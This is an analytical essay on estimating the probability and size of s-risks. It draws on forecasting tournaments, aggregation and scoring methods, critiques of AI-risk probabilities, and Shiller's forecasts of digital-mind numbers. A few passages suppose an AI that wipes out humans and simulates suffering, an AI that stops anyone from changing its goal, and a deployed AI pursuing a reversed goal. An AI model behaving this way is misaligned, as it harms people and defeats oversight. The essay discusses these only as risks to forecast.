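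Everyone estimated the probability of extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) and of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. The public call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, promised independent work first and teamwork afterwards, and there were four stages:

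1. Participants made their forecasts privately, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and participants revised again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams and made its last changes.

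Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation, and the institute paid cash prizes to those whose contributions their teammates voted most useful. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives medians for the 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts who answered the question about extinction caused by AI. The table shows these medians with the other main results. For AI and nuclear risks, "experts" means specialists in the relevant field.

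| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.5% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% | 6 |

The two groups agreed about natural causes, where geology and astronomy provide a rate. Karger infers from this that experts don't simply give higher numbers for everything. The groups disagreed where they had to rely on arguments, and estimates of s-risks also have to rely on arguments.

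The size of the gap depended heavily on the date in the question. For extinction caused by AI, the experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%), 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the superforecasters' median was 3% and the experts' was 7%. The questions were worded slightly differently, but the results again suggest that much of the disagreement was about timing. An s-risk survey could test whether disagreement is about timing by asking people to assume that a technology exists.

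Participants who rated one risk highly also tended to rate the others highly, even when the risks had little to do with each other. They may have had good reasons to think the world fragile or just been pessimists, and Karger says the data don't show which. Organisers of an s-risk survey could check for the same pattern by adding a few questions about unrelated dangers.

These forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

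### How far debate closed the gap

In their private first answers, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.5%, and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, these medians had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median, which had been twelve times the superforecasters', was still about eight times as high.

Karger attributes little of this to persuasion. More experts than superforecasters dropped out, and news about AI safety during those months may have reassured some of those who stayed. The quality of the discussion also varied a lot. In one exchange, an expert cited the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and neither developed the argument further.

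Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side "materially moved the other's views". They suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their opinions when they don't risk being embarrassed by the outcome. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Specialists in s-risks, who will never see their forecasts tested, could make the same mistakes.

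The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller and more intensive debate among the 22 sceptical and concerned people who disagreed less about the next 1,000 years than about this century. Eleven people from each side worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, whom staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and other effective altruists had recommended. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

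The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the project's arguments weren't the reason they had changed their forecasts. The institute considered four explanations for the disagreement:

- **Poor engagement.** The evidence was moderately against this. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well.
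- **Different expectations about the next few years.** This explained little. One of the best questions that anyone could find, to which the answer would be known by 2030, would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.
- **Different expectations about the long run.** The evidence for this was substantial. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.
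- **Different worldviews.** The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real-world demonstrations.

The arguments for expecting s-risks are mostly theoretical and have several steps. If the same two kinds of people debated s-risks, their estimates would probably start far apart and remain so, so a survey shouldn't be designed to depend on their agreement.

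### What structured methods protect against

Having experts first answer privately protects against anchoring and groupthink. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who offers 5% as a rough guess at the danger from a newly discussed threat. Others read it, hesitate to stray far from it, and publish figures near 5%. Newcomers then see an expert consensus, although only one person made an independent estimate. If everyone writes down a number before reading anyone else's, the organiser can see how much they agreed to begin with.

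The Delphi method adds anonymity. Participants don't know which answer came from the most senior person, so they can't defer to it, and they can change their own answers without embarrassment. Exchanging reasons helps participants who have misread the question or overlooked an argument. If one participant explains that they subtracted happiness from suffering, for example, the organiser can correct the misunderstanding before the next round.

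Some people will still move towards the middle of the group just because it is the middle. The organiser should keep the answers from every round and ask people why they moved. If the answers converge but hardly anyone can name an argument that changed their mind, the first-round answers probably better reflect what they believe. Delphi also doesn't correct for bias in who was selected, or for an assumption that all the participants share.

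Open debate lets people question each other directly, but it takes a lot of time. For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute replaced the months of online discussion with surveys of about 100 experts, partly because so many participants had dropped out of the tournament. Karger would ask fewer questions next time and give the debates more structure. An adversarial collaboration, like the one in 2023, is useful for finding out why people disagree, even if it doesn't change their forecasts.

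An s-risk study could combine these methods. Participants would answer privately with written reasons, read everyone's answers and reasons without names, and then answer privately again. Volunteers from the two ends of the range could then join a moderated call, followed by one more private answer.

### Three ways to average five answers

Suppose five experts give these probabilities for an s-risk: 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.001% and 0.00001%.

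| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the answers and divide by five | 2.2% |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the answers and take the fifth root | 0.025% |

The highest result is 88 times the lowest. The combining rule hardly matters when the answers are close together. For 20%, 30% and 40%, the arithmetic mean and the median are both 30%, and the geometric mean is 29%.

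Real experts can disagree even more than these five, whose answers span six orders of magnitude. The tournament's AI experts estimated the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2030, and the answers that titotal charted span ten orders of magnitude. Their answers for 2100 were closer together, but most still ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The AI experts' median for 2100 differs from the superforecasters' by a factor of only eight, so the choice of averaging rule can matter more than the choice of group.

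As with one person's spread-out inputs, the arithmetic mean is right if each expert is equally likely to have the correct probability. Multiplying the harm by this mean gives the average of the five experts' expected harms. But the mean depends heavily on the expert who said 10%, who supplies 90% of the total. If that person had said 50%, the mean would be 10.2%, and if they misread the question, the mean is nearly all error.

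The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which protects it from careless ones. The Forecasting Research Institute uses medians for the main results of the existential risk tournament. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that the median forecast was also much more accurate than a typical individual's on short-run questions. But the median of the five answers would still be 0.1% if the two highest had both been 90%, and anyone worried about a very large harm would want to know about those two answers.

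The geometric mean treats differences between answers as ratios. If the true probability is 0.1% and two experts are wrong by a factor of ten in opposite directions, they say 1% and 0.01%. The geometric mean of their answers is 0.1%, while the arithmetic mean is about 0.5%. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to low answers. If the most sceptical of the five experts lowered their answer by five orders of magnitude, the result would fall by a factor of ten. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and several superforecasters in the tournament answered zero.

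Taking the geometric mean of probabilities can also give inconsistent results. If one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 90%, the geometric mean is 30% for the event happening and 30% for it not happening, although the two should add up to 100%. Forecasters avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the odds, p / (1 − p), and converting the result back into a probability. In this example the odds are 1/9 and 9, so their geometric mean is 1, which is a probability of 50%. For the five s-risk answers, using odds changes the result only from 0.025% to 0.026%.

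Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, used the geometric mean of odds to combine its members' estimates of the probability that various catastrophes would kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. For AI, six answers between 1% and 40% gave 9.7%, where the arithmetic mean would be 17%. For an alien invasion, answers of 0.1%, 0.0001% and 0.00000025% gave 0.00014%, where the arithmetic mean would be 0.033%, more than 200 times higher. Samotsvety published the individual answers, so readers can combine them using a different rule.

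One of its forecasters had this problem with their own estimates. Their probability for AI kept moving between 0.2% and 20%, and they wondered about polling themselves and taking the geometric mean, which would be 2%. The arithmetic mean would be about 10%.

### When the harm is very large

All three averages of the five answers imply that an s-risk is unlikely, which is enough for some purposes. The differences between them matter when someone multiplies the probability by the harm. Suppose the s-risk would have 10^15 victims, as in the earlier example, and a funder could reduce its probability by 1% of its current value. For the same money, the funder could instead spare the 70 billion land animals killed for meat in one year.

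| Rule | Expected victims spared by reducing the s-risk | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 220 billion | Reducing the s-risk |
| Median | 10 billion | Sparing the animals |
| Geometric mean | 2.5 billion | Sparing the animals |

A funder who distrusts the expert who said 10% can give that expert less weight and still use an arithmetic mean, instead of switching to the median or the geometric mean. If they think there is a 1% chance that this expert is right, and divide the other 99% equally among the other four, the estimate is 0.37%. That is a sixth of the ordinary mean but about 15 times the geometric mean. Using the geometric mean here amounts to dismissing the highest answer almost completely, which is hard to justify without a specific reason to think it wrong.

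Past performance is little help in choosing the weights. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on short-run questions. Hadshar reports medians for the fifth of each group who best predicted other participants' answers. Their median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, well below the medians for the full groups. But that fifth included only five AI experts, and nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events in 2100.

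Averaging the two groups' medians assumes that the truth lies somewhere between them, but Karger points out that both groups could be too high or both too low. He prefers to work through a decision separately with each group's figures. Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether faster scientific progress is good for the world, and the results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. Karger says that when this happens, the decision-maker should be uncertain about the answer.

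## Checking estimates that no outcome will score

People who disagree about the probability of an s-risk may never see a result that settles the question. There is only one future to observe, so it can't show how often forecasts like theirs come true. They may also have to wait a very long time, as the worked question about farm-years would not close until the end of 2200. An s-risk might leave nobody to score the answers, as in the scenario where an AI wipes out humans and then simulates suffering civilisations. Survivors could also score the answers wrongly. If digital minds can suffer and nobody realises it, people in 2200 might record that no s-risk had happened while one was under way.

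Researchers have tried several indirect checks instead, nearly all of them on forecasts of extinction, AI progress or ordinary public events.

### How little rare events teach

Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 independent, comparable risks, another gives 0.1% to each, and none of them happens. The first forecaster's estimates imply about a 4.9% chance of that outcome (0.99^300), and the second's imply about 74% (0.999^300). The outcome was therefore about 15 times as likely under the second forecaster's estimates, so an observer who began by considering the two forecasters equally credible would end up about 94% confident in the lower figure.

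If 300 risks resolve without an event, the result favours an estimate of 0.1% per risk over one of 1% by about 15 to 1. This evidence is useful but fragile, because a single event among the 300 would reduce the ratio to about 1.5 to 1. Smaller probabilities are harder to tell apart. Favouring 0.01% over 0.1% by 15 to 1 would take about 3,000 risks without an event.

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Two common proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, both written here so that lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to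 what happened.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.998 | 6.9 |

If none of the 300 risks occurs, the two forecasters' Brier scores differ by about 0.0001 per risk, or 0.03 in total. Two people who gave 60% and 70% to the winner of a single election would differ by 0.07. The logarithmic score separates the forecasters better, by 2.7 over the 300 risks compared with 0.15 for the election. It also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

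The Brier score gives forecasters little incentive to report very small probabilities honestly. Someone who believes a probability is 1% but reports 0.1% worsens their expected score by 0.000081. If they had to pay $1,000 for each full point, misreporting would cost them about eight cents on average.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use a thought experiment to show how hard it is to detect a forecaster who overestimates very small probabilities. Forecaster F always reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does too, except that G reports 1% when the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would score better than G on the logarithmic score, and around a trillion on the Brier score.

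Those figures assume that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, luck affects them equally, and roughly a hundred thousand events would be enough under either rule. Nearly all the information comes from the 1% of events that fall below G's floor, so a test using only those events would need about a thousand. A habit of answering "1%" too often is therefore detectable in principle, but nobody has a thousand resolved questions about risks comparable to an s-risk.

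### Short-run accuracy

An alternative is to trust the people who do well on short-run questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The Good Judgment Project, the study that identified the first superforecasters, needed nine months to build such records.

By September 2025, 38 of the existential risk tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither the worried nor the sceptical participants had a clearly better record overall, though with so few questions, luck may have hidden a real difference in skill between them.

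On AI alone, however, the tournament's experts did better than its superforecasters. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but they are far from independent because all four reflect language models improving faster than expected. Experts did worse than superforecasters on some questions about green technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

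Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. Always predicting that nothing will happen would also be right about s-risks until one occurred.

More results will arrive in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1; if not, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

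The institute asks questions more often in its newer project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. In the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert takes. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

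The Forecasting Research Institute's panel can show within weeks whether its members underestimate how fast AI will progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the institute also plans to examine what its most accurate near-term forecasters believe about other topics. For s-risks, a forecaster's record on AI progress would help in judging their estimate of when digital minds might become technically possible. But someone could forecast AI progress perfectly and still not know whether the resulting systems can suffer, or whether anyone would intervene if they did.

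AI forecasters may eventually make these tests much larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A model can answer ten thousand questions about rare events far more cheaply than a panel can, which would help with the sample sizes above. The questions would still have to resolve, and none would be about an s-risk.

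### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasts with other people's forecasts when there is no outcome to score them against. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two independent groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median.

They explain the incentive with the question of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, which nobody now alive will see resolved. Anna, Bob and Charlie each win a prize if all three give the same answer. They can write 0 without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or get 500 million by serious modelling. Any shared answer wins, even 0. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

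The method can fail in at least four ways. A forecaster might copy a bias they expect in the other group, ignore information the other group won't have, make little effort, or agree on answers with a friend. Large teams reduce the second problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%.

In a June 2021 experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy and a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. They told a third group that nobody would score their answers. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the third. On another measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecast, the second group did slightly worse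 than the first.

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. However, a little research into oil prices brings almost anyone's estimate closer to the truth, and so closer to the panel's. More research into s-risks might not bring two people's estimates closer together.

In the model behind the method, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, so their best answer is a weighted average of their own estimate and the one they expect others to give. Karger and colleagues assume that people expect others to see roughly what they see, so the two estimates match. But an s-risk specialist may know that their own estimate differs from what others will say. Someone who believes 5% and expects a median of 0.1% should answer about 2.6% if the truth and the prize matter equally to them, and about 0.6% if the prize matters nine times as much. A bigger prize encourages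 more effort, but it also moves the answers of people with unusual views closer to what they expect others to say.

The tournament reduced this problem by asking people for their own forecasts and their predictions of other people's. Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts, but Hadshar reports that this was only because they were better at predicting one another. The two groups predicted experts equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts together, so their advantage may come from knowing one another rather than from better judgment about the future.

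Readers can also mistake a forecast of opinions for a forecast of events. Members of the expert panel forecast what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of recent AI progress, and their average answer was 23%. The first version of the report described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after titotal criticized it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. In one of his examples, a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The respondent should then give a 36% chance that the panel chooses "rapid".

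The distortion is worse for unlikely claims. Suppose a respondent gives a 1% chance that digital minds will be suffering on an astronomical scale in 2100. They expect a future panel to report this suffering 90% of the time if it is happening and 5% of the time if it isn't. The chance that the panel reports an s-risk is then about 5.9%, mostly from false alarms. As titotal recommends, a survey should ask for the respondent's own belief as well as for something the organisers can score.

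### Early indicators

An early indicator is an event that could happen within a few years and would change the estimate if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris want people on opposite sides of a debate to agree in advance on which events would change their estimates. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot of a similar idea. In the pilot, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters assumed various hypothetical test results and forecast the pace and social effects of AI progress.

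Writing down the conditional estimates beforehand prevents people from explaining away a surprise, and it can also expose mistakes. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, imagines one person who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Then a cyberattack that relies on AI shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, moves to 1 in 1,000. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%.

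The example shows that an indicator can matter much more to one person than to another, but the first person's numbers are inconsistent. They give the attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. Together, those figures imply a total of at least 1 in 100,000, which is ten times their original estimate of 1 in a million. An event with a probability of 1% can multiply an estimate by 100 at most, so anyone who would raise theirs by more than that after the event should raise it beforehand.

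Three indicators for s-risks could resolve by the end of 2030:

| Indicator | What it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A country or the EU has a law in force that limits how developers may treat AI systems, for the systems' own sake | Whether anyone would stop an incidental s-risk | Lawmakers may act because AI suffering has started to look more likely |
| A developer confirms that an AI system in public use pursued the reverse of an intended goal and caused at least $1 million in damage | The chance of a near miss | Developers may not report it, and the reversed goal may have nothing to do with suffering |
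| UN figures show fewer land animals killed for meat in 2028 than in 2025 | Whether societies reduce suffering that they profit from | Disease or high prices could cause a temporary fall |

Someone whose s-risk estimate is 0.9% might give the law a 20% chance of passing by 2030, and expect to revise the estimate to 0.5% if it passes and 1% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 1% = 0.9%. The most likely result, that the law doesn't pass, would barely change the estimate.

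That is probably typical, since even the best short-run questions explained little of the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. An indicator can test part of the reasoning behind an s-risk estimate, such as the assumption that nobody will protect digital minds, but not whether the original 0.9% was right.

### Coherence tests

A set of estimates is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, and an organiser can test this on the day of the survey. If a respondent gives 2% to an s-risk that involves digital minds and 1% to any s-risk over the same period, at least one answer is wrong, because a part can't be more likely than the whole. Karger and colleagues excluded 72 people from their experiment for giving logically impossible answers to at least two questions, such as a range whose bottom was higher than its middle.

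The tournament's results allow a less strict version of this test. Superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes add up to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. The difference could come from dangers the tournament's questions didn't cover. It could also be an artefact, because medians don't have to add up even if every individual's answers are consistent. An organiser should therefore check each person's answers separately.

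In an s-risk survey, the same comparison would show how much probability respondents assign to scenarios that nobody has thought of. Baumann suspects that these make up most s-risks. A respondent whose total barely exceeds the sum of the listed scenarios either disagrees with Baumann or forgot to account for the unknown scenarios.

Another test is to ask the same question twice. The expert panel did this in 2025 and 2026 with a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale whose top level is the rise of humans. After nine months, 74% of participants were within one level of their first forecast, 15% had moved up by more than one level, and 11% had moved down by more than one level. Some of those changes were presumably reactions to news, so a nine-month gap is too long to measure how steady people's judgments are.

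For s-risks, it would be better to wait a few weeks before asking people the same questions again, and to change the order so that they can't repeat their answers from memory. If a typical respondent's estimate changes by a factor of ten between the two rounds, a fivefold difference between two experts is little evidence that they disagree. Averaging each person's two answers would reduce this noise, but not a bias that affects both answers.

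A respondent can also pass every coherence test with an absurd estimate. An answer of 90% or one in a trillion satisfies the rules of probability as long as the respondent's other answers are consistent with it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy. They don't object to such forecasts in academic work, or to companies and individuals using them. But when a government restricts people's freedom, they say, it must give them reasons that they couldn't reasonably reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would have definite downsides but guard against a speculative danger. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

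An inductive estimate extrapolates from past cases. Insurers can do this for car accidents, where a different choice of past data might change the estimate by 20%. Political events such as a country leaving the eurozone are harder to estimate this way, but they still resemble other broken agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is much less like any past event. The extinction of other species, for instance, provides no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

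A deductive estimate follows from a reliable theory. The risk from asteroids can be estimated this way because astronomers know how often small ones hit the Earth and how that frequency falls with size, and physicists can calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

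Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the written explanations contained speculation but no quantitative models. A good record of forecasting elections doesn't show that someone's extinction estimates are reliable, because the skill may not carry over and because overestimating rare events hardly affects a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring avoids the long wait for outcomes, but they say it doesn't solve these two problems. They also expect the tournament's published medians to give future participants an obvious answer to copy.

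They think the estimates are probably too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast it. They also argue that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so harshly that it pushes uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range. This argument is weaker, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the ordinary average of the values they consider possible, not the highest.

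Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a probability is useful only if observations can correct it. If someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 30%, neither survival nor extinction would show that they were wrong. The essay prefers claims that researchers can test, such as that a particular kind of training makes a model deceptive. It also points out that governments prepare for pandemics without first agreeing on how likely the next one is.

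Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus when she replied, answers that people make forecasts whether or not they use numbers. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. She also thinks that changes in an estimate are informative. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. During the same period, news outlets published confident articles saying that Russia wouldn't invade.

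The Ukraine example shows that a crowd can respond sensibly to evidence, but it doesn't show that anyone's estimate of extinction is accurate. The Ukraine question resolved within months, and forecasters could watch troop movements. Hickman's argument that words such as "negligible" hide disagreements is stronger.

One reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter wanted the policies to work if the risk is high, too. Choosing such policies requires at least a rough idea of how high the risk might plausibly be, so the critique doesn't rule out every use of probability.

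Most of the critique applies more strongly to s-risks. A deductive estimate would need a theory of which systems can suffer, in addition to a theory of technology and politics. There is also far less subjective evidence. Dozens of experts and superforecasters have estimated the probability of human extinction by AI under the same rules, but no such group has done this for s-risks. Induction is a partial exception, because factory farming and slavery are closer precedents for an incidental s-risk than the extinction of other species is for human extinction by AI, though they don't supply a rate.

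The critique's conclusion is still limited to public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to a donor risking their own money on digital minds research because of a 0.9% estimate, but their objection would apply fully to a government that banned the creation of digital minds because of the same estimate. Requiring developers to report signs of distress in their systems would be cheaper and easier to reverse than a ban, and supporters could defend the requirement without claiming to know whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%.

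## Estimating the size of the harm and the expected value

The farm-year question fixed four levels of suffering in advance, so respondents only had to supply probabilities. Calculating an expected value also requires estimating the size of the harm. That estimate can easily be less certain than the probability, because it has no obvious upper limit.

### Four components

A simple model of the harm multiplies four quantities:

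harm = number of beings × duration × intensity × moral weight

The number is how many beings suffer at a typical moment, and the duration is how long the situation lasts. Intensity is how bad the experience is for each of them. Moral weight is how much a given experience counts in one kind of being, such as a digital mind, compared with another, such as a person. An estimator who counts everyone who ever lives should use the average length of a life as the duration, or the calculation will count time twice.

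Evidence about numbers is the easiest to find. People keep records of farmed animals, and engineers can estimate how many computations a given amount of hardware could run. Numbers beyond Earth are much harder to estimate. DiGiovanni cites an estimate that billions of planets in the Milky Way could sustain life, but nobody knows whether any of them do.

Some past regimes lasted for centuries, but none lasted a million years. DiGiovanni gives two reasons why a future regime might. An AI that pursues a goal has an incentive to stop anyone from changing that goal, in itself or in its successors. Civilizations that have spread across astronomical distances may also be unable to coordinate a reform.

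The intensity of suffering can matter as much as the number of beings who suffer. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, describes a future in which 90% of a vast population suffers at medium intensity and 10% suffers at strong or unbearable intensity. If strong suffering is 10 times as bad as medium suffering, the worst-off tenth accounts for about 53% of the harm. If it is 1,000 times as bad, that tenth accounts for 99%, and the total harm is about 53 times larger than in the first case. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* considers the case where badness rises so steeply with intensity that no physically possible amount of milder suffering could be worse than one instance of the most extreme kind.

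Moral weight has the least evidence behind it, because it depends on theories of consciousness and on ethics. Caviola and Saad's respondents disagreed widely about how much minds with enormous capacities for welfare would contribute to the total.

### Rethink Priorities on the number of digital minds

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, forecasts how many digital minds will exist each year until 2050. It is the most detailed recent work on any of the four components.

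Shiller defines a digital mind differently from this reference, as a system that shows enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. A system could have all five and feel nothing, so Shiller's figures cover candidates for moral concern, which may or may not suffer.

The first of Shiller's two methods starts from demand. It goes through possible uses, such as virtual friends, robot labourers and characters in simulated worlds. For each use, a computer repeatedly draws random values for the date of the first viable product, the size of the market, the speed of adoption and the share of products that would qualify as minds. For robot pets, half of the runs assume that nobody ever develops a suitable product. In the rest it arrives around 2028 to 2032, the potential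 customers are 5–25% of the world's pet owners, and roughly 10–30% of those eventually buy one. Adding up all the uses gives these totals:

| Year | Median | Mean | 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

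The last column is more extreme than its label suggests, because it assumes that every use reaches its upper limit at the same time.

The mean is 55 times the median in 2030 and 9 times the median in 2050. Virtual employees are one reason for the gap. Their median for 2050 is zero, because companies may well prefer specialised software with no personality, but their mean is 1.26 billion and their upper figure is 9.9 billion. An expected value calculation has to use the mean, and using the median as a best guess would leave virtual employees out altogether.

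Shiller also weights the minds by how active they are and how strongly they show the five traits. Each trait scores from 1 to 3, and the trait weight is the square of the total divided by 225, the highest possible square. A virtual friend has a trait weight of 0.87 and runs for 6 hours a week. A virtual employee has a trait weight of 0.36 but runs all the time, so it counts for about 12 times as much as a friend. A virtual researcher has the same trait weight as an employee but does ten years of thinking per year, so it counts for about 116 times as much as a friend. The trait weight measures resemblance to a person, so it is at best a rough stand-in for moral weight.

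The second method starts from the supply of computing power. It multiplies the world's total by the share assumed to run digital minds, then divides by the amount one mind needs. In a moderate scenario for 2050, with a share of 0.01%, the world could run 2.3 billion minds at once if each needed as much computing power as a small language model from 2023, or 3.3 million if each needed as much as one estimate for a human brain. Across all of Shiller's scenarios for 2050, the estimates range from about 1,000 minds to 222 trillion. Shiller concludes that computing power probably won't be the main limit, and that the number will depend more on whether people want software that resembles a person.

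Shiller calls the results highly preliminary and treats the computing scenarios as lower bounds because they leave out the possibility that AI will speed up hardware progress.

Even 91 billion digital minds is not much more than the number of land animals that people kill for meat in a year, so a disaster for all of them might still fall below Baumann's threshold, unless each mind suffered far more than a farmed animal or counted for far more morally. To estimate the size of an s-risk, an estimator would have to extrapolate well beyond 2050 and estimate the other three components separately.

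### A ladder with three rungs

Let one unit be all the suffering on Earth so far, and suppose an estimator considers events of three sizes:

| Suffering | Probability | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1% | 0.01 units |
| 1 million units | 0.01% | 100 units |
| 1 trillion units | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 units |

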